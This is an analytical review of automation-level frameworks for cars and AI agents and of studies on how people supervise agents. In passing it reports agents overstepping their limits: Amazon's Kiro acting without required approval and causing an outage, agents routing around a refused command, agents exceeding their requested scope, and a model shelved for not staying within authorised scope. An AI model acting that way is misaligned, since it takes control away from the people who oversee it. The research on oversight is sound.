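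Canellas and Haga blame the levels for a pattern of fatal crashes. Their main example is Walter Huang, an engineer who died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a motorway barrier in California. Tesla said the crash could only have happened because he was not paying attention. When they wrote, Canellas and Haga counted six fatal crashes of automated vehicles, five involving Teslas at Level 2.

They compare the Level 2 driver to someone on a two-person team where only the teammate has the instructions. She has to finish the job without warning if the teammate can't, and she takes all the blame if the team fails. In their view, engineers designing Level 2 systems automate what they can and leave the rest to the driver, without asking whether the remaining tasks add up to a job a person can do. The driver has to supervise for long periods, judge when the system can't handle a situation, and then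 take over immediately.

Canellas and Haga also argue that nearly 70 years of research on monitoring had made crashes like Huang's foreseeable. A court can hold a designer liable for an accident if scientists already knew that such accidents were systematically related to a precaution the designer did not take. If Canellas and Haga are right, a carmaker can no longer use a driver's inattention as a complete defence, because it should have expected that inattention.

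This is a reasonable case against relying on a driver to supervise without helping her do so, but a much weaker case against the scale. Tesla could have built the same car and given the driver the same duties without SAE's levels. The definition of Level 2 also states those duties plainly, so a driver who read it would know she had to keep watching. To show that the levels contributed to the crashes, Canellas and Haga would need evidence that designers or regulators made worse decisions because of them. They do show that the scale could have contributed, because it gave an unsafe division of work a respectable name and a place in regulation.

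The levels seem to have worked better as a vocabulary for engineers and researchers than for drivers. Canellas and Haga cite a survey of 1,212 owners of cars with driver-assistance systems, many of whom were willing to look away from the road or do other things while using them. The survey's researchers suspected that some owners did not understand that they still had to pay attention. Engineers know from the term "Level 2" that the driver must watch the road, but a driver who has never seen the definition may notice only that the car is steering itself.

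### What drivers do at Level 2

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) shows the value of a shared vocabulary. It combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared Level 2 with manual driving, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators. The SAE definitions let Vasta and Biondi select studies with the same division of work between driver and car and exclude those that tested only Level 3.

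Their effect sizes can be read in the same way as Hedges' g in Johnson's meta-analysis. In this table, a positive number means more of the behaviour at Level 2 than in manual driving:

| Outcome | Independent samples | Average effect | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 26 | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road | 17 | +0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side tasks, all studies | 10 | +0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
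| Side tasks, simulators | 3 | +0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Side tasks, real roads | 7 | +0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

If drivers normally looked away 20 per cent of the time, and this varied between drivers by about 8 percentage points, an effect of 0.51 would raise the figure to about 24 per cent. That is roughly 25 extra seconds in ten minutes. The danger would depend on how long each glance lasted. Vasta and Biondi refer to NHTSA guidelines that treat single glances of more than two seconds as a sign of distraction, but an average effect can't show how many glances were that long.

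Not all of this looking away is necessarily bad. The studies counted glances at the instrument panel as looking away, but a Level 2 driver may be checking that the system is still on. The effect was smaller, at about 0.40, for glances at other places off the road. Some of the measures also counted wide scanning from side to side, which could include looking for hazards. In one simulator study, Level 2 drivers spent more time than manual drivers looking at cues that helped them anticipate what other traffic would do.

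The result for side tasks, such as using a phone, is less certain. The overall effect depends heavily on three simulator samples, and the seven samples from real roads showed no significant difference. People may text more readily in a simulator because they can't get hurt. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias, which suggests that studies with no clear effect were less likely to be published. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than the average across studies. One road study followed two groups of drivers for at least a year. The group of 30 did more visual and manual side tasks at Level 2, but the group of 120 did not.

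There were also signs of publication bias for workload, but adding unpublished studies that found no effect would only strengthen the conclusion that Level 2 makes little difference. That conclusion conflicts with the expectation that workload falls steadily as the level rises. In a 2014 meta-analysis, de Winter and colleagues had found lower workload in automated driving, but they used only drivers' own ratings, relied mainly on simulator studies, and combined partial with high automation. Perhaps workload falls abruptly, at the level where the driver no longer has to supervise.

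The workload result also depends on how researchers measured workload and whether drivers had a side task. When drivers had a side task in both conditions, they rated manual driving as more demanding than Level 2 driving, with an effect size of 0.58. Without a side task, the ratings did not differ significantly. Drivers reacted slightly worse to signals at Level 2, which usually indicates a higher workload but can also indicate boredom.

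Vasta and Biondi suggest that Level 2 drivers look around because they have too little to do. This is plausible, but their finding that workload did not fall seems to count against it. They could reply that drivers bring their workload back to normal by looking for something else to do. To test this, researchers would have to measure workload early in a drive, before drivers started to look away, and see whether those with the lowest workload later looked away most.

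Vasta and Biondi's averages come from experiments that compared two conditions and measured the results, so they are better evidence about behaviour than the airline interviews or the drilling workshop. They support the concern that supervising drivers let their attention wander. But they compare only Levels 0 and 2, so they can't show whether driver behaviour follows the order of the levels across the whole scale. Vasta and Biondi also excluded studies that looked only at drivers taking over, so the averages don't show how well a Level 2 driver recovers when the automation fails.

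### Skipping the middle levels

In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) argue for a "cliff-edge" principle, under which engineers should keep the driver in control until automation can do the whole task with perfect reliability, then move straight to full automation. They object to the levels in between because people come to rely on a system that works nearly all the time and are then unprepared when it fails.

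Young and Stanton don't want to waste the technology in the meantime. Adaptive cruise control uses sensors to measure the distance to the car in front and adjusts the speed. They would use the same sensors to tell the driver that she is too close and let her slow down herself. Designers could also make brake lights easier to judge, which might prevent some rear-end collisions without any automation. Young and Stanton's principle still allows machines to do tasks that need no conscious thought or are beyond human ability, such as keeping the wheels from slipping.

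Young and Stanton need levels to state their principle, which they illustrate on a scale from 0 to 5. Canellas and Haga, by contrast, object to the scale and want designers to plan for teamwork between car and driver. Young and Stanton also disagree with researchers who hoped that intermediate levels would keep people involved. Kaber's version of Level 3, which gives the driver more monitoring to do, would not satisfy Young and Stanton, because the driver would still be supervising a machine.

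Young and Stanton's article reviews earlier work and presents no new data. Their principle is also stricter than safety requires. Human drivers make mistakes too, so an imperfect system could still save many lives. Young and Stanton acknowledge this argument and cite models in which automated vehicles only slightly safer than people save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They answer that such estimates may not account for how automation changes drivers' behaviour.

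Researchers could combine both points in one comparison. Suppose 1,000 people a year die on a country's roads with manual driving, and full automation is 20 years away. If partial automation would reduce deaths to 900 a year, even after counting the drivers who fail to take over, waiting for full automation would lead to 2,000 more deaths, but if it would raise deaths to 1,100, waiting would prevent 2,000. Showing that drivers look away more at Level 2 does not settle which case is real, because the automation might prevent more crashes than the inattention causes. Drivers might also do better with warnings than with manual driving or Level 2, so a fair comparison would include the kind of support that Young and Stanton recommend.

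Level 4 also fits the principle poorly. A taxi that drives itself only within one city, and stops safely when it can't continue, has no driver to lose concentration. It avoids much of what Young and Stanton object to, although they say the problems disappear only when a system can do the whole task in all situations without human oversight, which is close to Level 5.

Developers would still need people to supervise automation even if they sold nothing between manual and fully automated cars, because they have to test unfinished systems on real roads. The sixth fatal crash on Canellas and Haga's list involved an Uber test vehicle in Arizona in 2018. In response, Uber installed equipment to detect when the people supervising its cars were not paying attention.

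## How current frameworks grade the autonomy of AI agents

The driving levels became a model for grading other AI systems. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes levels for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Morris and colleagues thought the driving levels had allowed people to discuss policy and progress clearly, and they wanted the same for AGI.

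"Levels of AGI" grades AI systems mainly on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "competent" AGI, for example, does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most mental tasks. The paper grades autonomy separately, on a scale that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes in six levels: no AI, or AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or fully autonomous agent. More capable AI makes more of these levels possible, but people still have to choose one. A system that could file a company's taxes alone might still work as a consultant, answering the accountant's questions while she does the filing.

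Later scales focus on AI agents, although researchers don't agree on what an agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that people use the word for a system that calls a tool, one that pursues an objective over many steps, and one that adapts its behaviour over time. Two scales for "AI agents" may therefore have been written for quite different systems.

### Five roles for the user

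Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The user is the person or AI agent that makes the initial request. Feng and colleagues name each level after the user's role, so a "consultant" is a person who advises an AI. Morris and colleagues had earlier used some of the same words for the AI's role, including "consultant" for an AI that advises a person.

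Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as the developer's decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. To illustrate this, they keep the agent the same at every level. It shares a computer with its user and can operate the screen, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

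At Level 1 the user is an *operator* who plans the work herself. When she opens a search engine, the agent suggests queries about the use of generative AI. When she reads a report, she can click a button for a summary. When she downloads data and opens a code editor, the agent offers to complete her code. It acts only when she asks it to or accepts a suggestion.

At Level 2 she is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, and she edits it so that the agent reads the reports and she handles the hypotheses and data analysis. They work at the same time and put their findings in a shared document. If an article is behind a paywall, the agent tells her, and she decides to skip it. If the agent gets stuck in a loop or invents references, she can take over that part of the work.

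At Level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks her which topics to explore and whether its sources are reliable. When she tells the agent that she wants to see the research questions before it does any data analysis, it produces a new plan without that step. She can pause the agent and request changes, but she can't edit its work freely or take over.

At Level 4 she is an *approver*. Before the agent starts, she specifies which actions need her approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent shows her its plan without asking for comments, and chooses the datasets itself. If an analysis tool needs an access key that she doesn't have, the agent changes the analysis. Near the end it proposes a casual report in bullet points, which she can accept or reject.

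At Level 5 she is an *observer*. The agent chooses the research questions, finds the data, writes the code and polishes the report without asking her anything. She can read a log of what it does, but after her initial request, her only control is an emergency switch that stops everything.

The framework also specifies which controls a developer must provide at each level, with examples of systems as they were in June 2025:

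| Level | User's role | Required controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User manages the plan and starts or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Either side can hand over control, and both can see progress | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | User can give detailed feedback as well as simple approval | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | Agent requests approval for consequential actions, under conditions the user can change | Devin |
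| 5 | Observer | Emergency off switch | The AI Scientist |

These controls make the scale more useful to a designer than the short version of the 1978 list, which left out most of what the operator does. At Level 2, the shared view of progress makes the agent's work observable, and the user's ability to take over makes the agent directable. Feng and colleagues therefore arrived at two of the three properties that coactive design requires, although they don't cite that method.

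Level 4 is imprecise because an agent can work at different levels of the 1978 scale within a single task. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions to produce the economic report and asks for approval of three. It is at Level 5 for those three, because it needs the user's permission, and at Level 7 or above for the other 197, because it acts without asking. The user's experience depends heavily on which actions count as consequential, which Feng and colleagues list as an open question.

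They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. Another agent might have dozens of tools but ask its user before using any of them. A developer worried about the second agent could reduce its agency by removing some of its tools, or reduce its autonomy by making it ask more often.

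### Certifying and testing the level

Carmakers assign their own SAE levels, but Feng and colleagues want an outside check on AI developers. They propose an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and environment. The issuer could be a company, a government agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models.

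The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. The issuer would run private tests before granting the certificate. A developer who later gave the agent a tool for changing a database would have to renew the certificate, because the agent might now need approval in new situations.

Certificates could help developers combine agents from different companies. A team of only Level 1 agents would get nothing done, because each would be waiting for instructions. Feng and colleagues also think certificates could improve companies' safety frameworks, some of which ask whether an AI system can complete a dangerous task autonomously. A Level 4 agent may fail this test only because it stops to request approval. If one click from a user would let it finish, it is about as risky as a Level 5 agent that passes.

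One proposed way to find an agent's level is an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a required success rate, a user joins in and gives approvals, as at Level 4. If that isn't enough, the user also gives feedback, as at Level 3, and so on down the levels. The agent's level depends on how much user involvement it needed to reach the required rate.

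This test fits badly with the idea that the level is a design decision. Suppose an agent completes 70 per cent of the tasks alone and 85 per cent with approvals. It is at Level 4 if the required rate is 80 per cent, but the same agent with the same design is at Level 5 if the required rate is 65 per cent. The test mostly measures how much help the agent needs, but a certificate is supposed to guarantee that the agent won't act without the human involvement its level requires. A more direct test would give the agent 1,000 opportunities to take a consequential action and count how often it acted without asking.

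### Autonomy as one of four measures

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They adapted their scale from the one for cars, and use "principal" for the person or system that directs the agent:

- A.0: The system can act only as the principal dictates.
- A.1: It can do one automated task, and the principal directly oversees everything else.
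- A.2: It can do a range of tasks, while the principal stays engaged and ready to take control.
- A.3: It can do most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions.
- A.4: It can do all tasks in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold.
- A.5: It can do all tasks without oversight or control.

The lower levels depend partly on how many tasks an agent does, which causes the same problem as counting functions in air traffic control. An agent that books a flight does one task if the analyst calls it "booking", but a range of tasks if she lists searching, comparing fares, paying and updating the calendar. The agent could therefore move from A.1 to A.2 without doing anything differently.

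Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't expect autonomy alone to describe an agent. They add efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and the generality of its abilities. Each has its own scale from 0 to 5, and together the four ratings make an "agentic profile". They rated four systems themselves:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
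|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy rating, but AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go, while Claude could send instructions to other computer systems. A regulator who saw only the autonomy ratings would miss this difference. The four-number profile is a reasonable answer to the complaint that one number leaves out too much, although a regulator would still have to decide how to weigh the four numbers against each other.

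The scale is meant to match oversight to the agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that an A.1 agent might need only periodic review, while an A.4 agent might need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. They consider A.5 undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited, and developers have robustly aligned it with what people want.

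*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) takes the stricter position stated in its title. Its levels rise as the user provides less input and the developers write less of the code, because people then give up more control to the agent. But user input and developer-written code don't always decrease together. For example, the scale doesn't clearly show whether an agent that writes most of its own code but asks its user before running any of it ranks above or below one that follows a fixed program all year without asking anyone.

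### Separating ability from permission

The most practical framework comes from engineers at ExxonMobil. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, published in July, complain that most scales confuse what an agent can do with what an organisation should let it do. They compare an agent to an employee who is fully able to do a job but still needs a manager's approval. Their framework therefore gives each system two levels:

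| Level | Allowed autonomy (A) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Hands on": a person calls the agent for one limited task | Recognises patterns and returns results when called |
| 2 | "Instructions on": the agent advises and a person acts | Reasons well enough to help with decisions |
| 3 | "Eyes on": the agent does work in several steps under supervision | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that a person has defined |
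| 4 | "Mind on": a person sets goals and limits but doesn't approve each step | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal |
| 5 | "Mind off": people set policies and the agent operates within them | Runs a whole operation, monitoring and adapting as it goes |

Reviewers first assess the system's capability, which sets the highest permission it can have, so only 15 of the 25 possible pairs of capability and permission levels are allowed. They then consider the likely harm, whether anyone could reverse the agent's actions, and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

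One of the company's systems finds and fills gaps in data from drilling sensors. When an engineer asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent sends the request to a second agent, which locates the gaps. A third reads the logs to find the cause, and a fourth starts a job to fill in the missing data. Each specialised agent has a capability of C3, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because it can divide a goal into steps and coordinate them. The company allows it only A3, so a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions.

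Their reasons for choosing A3 are a little inconsistent. They say they rejected A4 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data or cause "silent" losses of quality, but that A3 is safe enough partly because the repairs are reversible. A supervisor can reverse a silent error only after discovering it, so the supervisor also has to be able to notice errors.

The company's other example is an agent that helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It can search databases, interpret equipment drawings and calculate equipment sizes, which makes it C3. The company limits it to advice, at A2, because nobody can undo installing the wrong equipment down a well. Zheng and colleagues reason that an engineer can catch a bad recommendation before anyone acts on it, but they don't report how often this happens.

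Zheng and colleagues say that the two systems demonstrate the framework's effectiveness in managing risk. The examples show that reviewers can use the framework to reach a decision and explain it, but the paper does not compare the two systems with similar ones that the company approved in another way. It is also unknown whether different teams would assign the same levels, which Zheng and colleagues plan to study next.

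Level A3 also covers very different arrangements. A person may have to approve an action, or the action may go ahead without approval if it is reversible or its harm can be limited. The first is Level 5 on the 1978 scale, while the second could be Level 7. A manager who knows only that an agent has A3 permission can't tell whether her staff will see its actions before or after they happen.

### Using levels to classify risk

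In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, also published in July, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) use levels as one input to a risk assessment. They place their work in the tradition of the 1978 scale, the 2000 model and the driving levels, then adopt the five user roles from Feng and colleagues. An assessor picks the role that fits best and also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how sensitive its data are and whether anyone can undo its actions.

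The result is one of three risk tiers, each with recommended precautions. A low-risk agent needs basic ones such as audit logs, while a high-risk agent may need outside validation and the approval of the company's board. The rules for the tiers are:

- High risk: any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at Level 5.
- Medium risk: the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Level 3 or 4 also moves a borderline agent up from low risk.
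- Low risk: every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

Under these rules, the autonomy level should almost never change the result. Autonomy is already one of the twelve dimensions, and it scores 1 only if a person is involved in every action. An agent at Level 3 or 4 would normally score at least 2 on that dimension, which already makes it medium risk, and an agent at Level 5 would score 3. The level mainly guards against an assessor scoring the dimension wrongly.

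The average never changes the risk tier, although Liu and colleagues say that it helps to separate low from medium risk. It can reach 1.5 only if at least one dimension scores 2 or more, which is already enough for medium risk.

Liu and colleagues' examples also show how much a rating depends on who does the scoring. They rate a typical purchasing and payments agent as medium risk, at Level 3, with a score of 1 for its authority to act. By their own definitions, a 1 means the agent only reads information or gives advice, and full authority to carry out transactions scores 3. An assessor who gave a 3 to an agent with full payment authority would rate it high risk. They call the scores illustrative and acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

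### Anthropic's index of AI research

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses levels to measure change over time. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that the share of its own AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. This share includes work at a level the company calls AL4, where people still supervise the work.

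Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* had already argued that people need direct evidence like these figures from inside AI companies, because public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. It had used a similar method in January, when Claude answered a fixed set of questions about anonymised records of its conversations, including how much autonomy people had given it (Anthropic, 2026). A model can read far more records than a team of researchers and apply the same instructions to all of them. But it may overlook the same things as the model whose work it is rating, and the company has a commercial interest in the result. Researchers could check the ratings by rating a sample themselves without seeing the model's.

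A percentage based on levels also depends on where the rater draws the line. Suppose AI leads 26 of a laboratory's 100 pieces of work and falls just short of leading another 15. A slightly more generous rater would report 41 per cent instead of 26. If a company replaced its rating model between two measurements, some of the change could come from the new rater, so it would need to rate the work from both periods with the same model.

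The share of work that AI leads also depends on whether it is measured in pieces or hours. If each of the 26 pieces takes an hour and each of the other 74 takes ten, AI leads 26 per cent of the pieces but only about 3 per cent of the hours (26 of 766).

### How the frameworks compare

| Framework | What the level measures | Who assigns it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | How far the agent is designed to work without its user | Developer, with an outside body certifying the maximum | Designing and certifying agents |
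| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How far the agent can act without direction or control | Nobody specified | Matching oversight to the agent |
| Zheng and colleagues | What the agent may do, and separately what it can do | Company's reviewers | Approving systems for use |
| Liu and colleagues | The user's role | Person assessing the agent | Choosing a risk tier and precautions |
| Anthropic's index | How far Claude leads a piece of research | Anthropic's models | Tracking change over time |

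The same system can get a different number from each framework. ExxonMobil's data repair system has a capability of 4 and a permission of 3. It would probably be at Level 4 on the scale of user roles, because the supervisor's main job is to approve consequential actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel might give it A.3, because it relies on a person for critical decisions.

The frameworks also differ in how much they take from human factors research. Feng and colleagues don't cite the 1978 scale, the 2000 model or the driving levels. Their closest links to that research are a 2024 taxonomy of robot autonomy and the work of Morris and colleagues, who used the driving levels as a model. Liu and colleagues adopted Feng and colleagues' framework and trace their levels back to 1978, a connection that Feng and colleagues don't make.

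Kasirzadeh and Gabriel name the SAE standard for driving automation and a 2016 review of automation taxonomies by Vagia and colleagues as models for their scale. They call the SAE levels helpful and don't mention any of the objections to levels when they explain their own scale. Liu and colleagues present the SAE levels as proof that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice, without citing anyone who disagrees. Liu and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues do not cite Dekker and Woods, the Defense Science Board, or Jamieson and Skraaning.

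*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) compares its own scale for agents, which runs from no autonomy at L0 to full autonomy at L5, with ten levels of robot autonomy that it credits to Beer and colleagues. But Endsley and Kaber had already used the same ten names in 1999, from "manual control" and "action support" to "supervisory control" and "full automation". A reader who traces the levels only to robotics might never learn that they had been tested in an experiment.

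Zheng and colleagues mention Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale once, when they advise organisations that want to move the boundaries between levels to consult it. The scale was never meant to guide such design decisions.

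## What the human factors evidence implies for AI agent levels

Nearly all the evidence on levels of automation comes from pilots, plant operators, drivers and students. Applying it to people who supervise AI agents is an inference, although a few studies from 2025 and 2026 test parts of it directly.

### One coding agent at four levels

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent can read any file in the project without asking, and keeps a log that she can open. Before it runs a command, such as a test of the payment code, it shows her the command and waits for approval. It hands some of the work to two other agents and tells her afterwards. When the fix is ready, it tells her it will publish the new code to the live shop in ten minutes unless she stops it.

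| What the agent does | What the developer can do | Level on the 1978 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Reads files | Open the log | 8 |
| Runs commands | Approve or refuse each one | 5 |
| Delegates work | Read about it afterwards | 7 |
| Publishes the repair | Veto it within ten minutes | 6 |

The average is 6.5, the level Inagaki gave to a machine that announces an action nobody can stop. This agent never does that. The user roles proposed by Feng and colleagues fit only a little better. The developer is mostly an approver, which is Level 4, but an agent at that level should request approval for consequential actions. This agent takes its most consequential action without her approval if she is away.

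The four-stage model of 2000 gives a fuller description:

| Stage | Who does the work | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Agent reads the files and error messages | High |
| Analyse it | Agent works out why the shop charges twice | High |
| Decide | Agent chooses; developer approves commands and can veto publication | 5, 6 or 7, depending on the action |
| Act | Agent runs the commands and publishes | Full |

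This shows that the developer takes part only in decisions, and that she judges each command using reading and analysis she didn't do. "Level 5" would describe her equally well if she had found the cause herself and let the agent type the commands. She might catch more mistakes in that case, but this is an inference. Laboratory participants seemed to recover worse when automation went beyond analysis to choosing actions, but only two experiments support that.

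Even the decision stage has three levels, and the table leaves out which systems the agent may access. It would look the same whether the agent's commands ran on a practice copy of the payment database or on the real one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe a case where access mattered. While working on a bug, Amazon's Kiro agent had the same elevated access as one of the company's engineers. It went ahead without the approval that two people normally had to give, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about thirteen hours.

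The table also doesn't show who supervises the other two agents. If they send their commands to the first agent for approval, the developer never sees those commands, even though, as far as she can tell, the system still "asks before running commands".

Refusing permission may also achieve less than it did in 1978. An undersea robot arm at Level 5 stays parked if the operator says no. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents look for another way to do the task after a refusal. A developer might refuse a command that deletes old payment records, then approve a script that deletes the same records.

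The practitioners in that study also had agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. The shop's agent, for example, could repair the double charge and then rewrite the discount rules in the same file. Scope is a practical concern for model developers too. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

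### Experiments on supervising agents

If the routine–failure trade-off applies to agents, more automation should help when the agent is right but make its mistakes harder to catch or fix. Researchers could test this by giving people agents with different degrees of automation, letting them get used to the agents, and then making the agents fail.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, came closest to this. Their analysis covers 248 online participants, who each did six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, with an agent in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions as it carried the plan out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The results for three of the tasks differ sharply:

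| Correct results | Neither | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |
| Task 4: sound plan | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Task 1: flawed plan | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Task 6: sound plan, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

The trade-off concerns people who could step in but are no longer ready to. These results resemble it, because the agent did best alone when its plan was sound and people helped when it went wrong, but participants in the "neither" group had no way to correct the agent. Their zero on Task 1 therefore doesn't show whether they had lost track of what it was doing.

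In the experiment, participants who could intervene still corrected few failures. Even when they could control both planning and execution, only 13 per cent got Task 1 right. Most participants trusted the plans whether they were sound or flawed, and because half were flawed, that trust was justified about half the time. Taking part in planning and execution also increased participants' mental load.

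*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when they need to intervene. Thirty-six participants each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent that wrote directly into the file. Before handing over the code, they could read it, run it, change it or question the agent. The code was correct in two tasks and failed a visible check in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

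Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects and beginners 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the ones where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into making the repair.

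Seeing a failure may have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. These catches add up to 13, but the overall rate Dissanayake and colleagues give for defects after a visible failure implies 14. If the missing catch belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 2 of 11.

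In these silent defects, the automation itself was wrong but appeared to have succeeded. Wickens and colleagues found that the disputed experiment with nuclear crews lacked this kind of failure. The coding experiment shows that people often miss a coding agent's plausible errors, but the degree of automation was the same throughout. Nobody worked with an agent that only suggested a line at a time, so it is still an inference that people would have missed fewer errors that way.

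More information about the agent's work doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the first of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people missed small but important errors even though the screen listed the agent's steps and summarised them along the way.

All these participants checked work that researchers had given them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in their own work is only beginning. People may check more carefully when they will have to repair any damage themselves, or less carefully when they have a deadline.

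### Records of agents in use

Wang and colleagues studied failures outside the laboratory, using 695 incidents from two public databases. They classed autonomy as low if the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and as high if the agent took the lead. They sorted the failures into 12 kinds, such as insufficient control and errors that nobody noticed in time. All 12 kinds occurred at both levels of autonomy.

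The level did affect what users could do about a failure. One woman asked an image tool to make her photograph look more professional, and it went beyond the request by lightening her skin and giving her blue eyes, but she could throw the picture away. OpenAI's Operator agent also went beyond the request when a journalist asked it to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31 before he could reject the purchase.

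This supports the idea that autonomy matters, but incident records can't show how often each kind of failure happens. Wang and colleagues also checked a sample of the records their search had left out and found that 8.2 per cent belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 incidents.

Developers have much larger records of ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

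Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when necessary, instead of approving every action. That is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions follows from the change in settings, because users who no longer approve each command have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad one. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have always differed from those who gave up after ten. And 17 per cent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so an interruption doesn't necessarily show that the user found a mistake.

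Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports second-hand that users approve 93 per cent of the agent's requests. We can't tell from this rate whether users review requests carefully without also knowing which requests were dangerous. If 5 of every 100 are dangerous, a careful user who refuses exactly those five approves 95 per cent. A user who refuses seven at random approves 93 per cent and will probably let all five dangerous ones through.

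*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage involving agents and computer files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval request lacked the information they needed to judge it. One request to run a short setup script looked routine, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run.

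### A company that doubled its output

The longest record of agents in use comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before merging.

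Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The company merged 91 per cent of them at the start and 85 per cent at the end, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. This might suggest that the company benefited from more automation without the drawbacks.

Because developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to that of co-workers in the same month. Their main estimate is a 46 per cent increase, well below the doubling in the raw figures. This is still good evidence for the routine half of the trade-off, though it comes from a company they chose as a favourable case.

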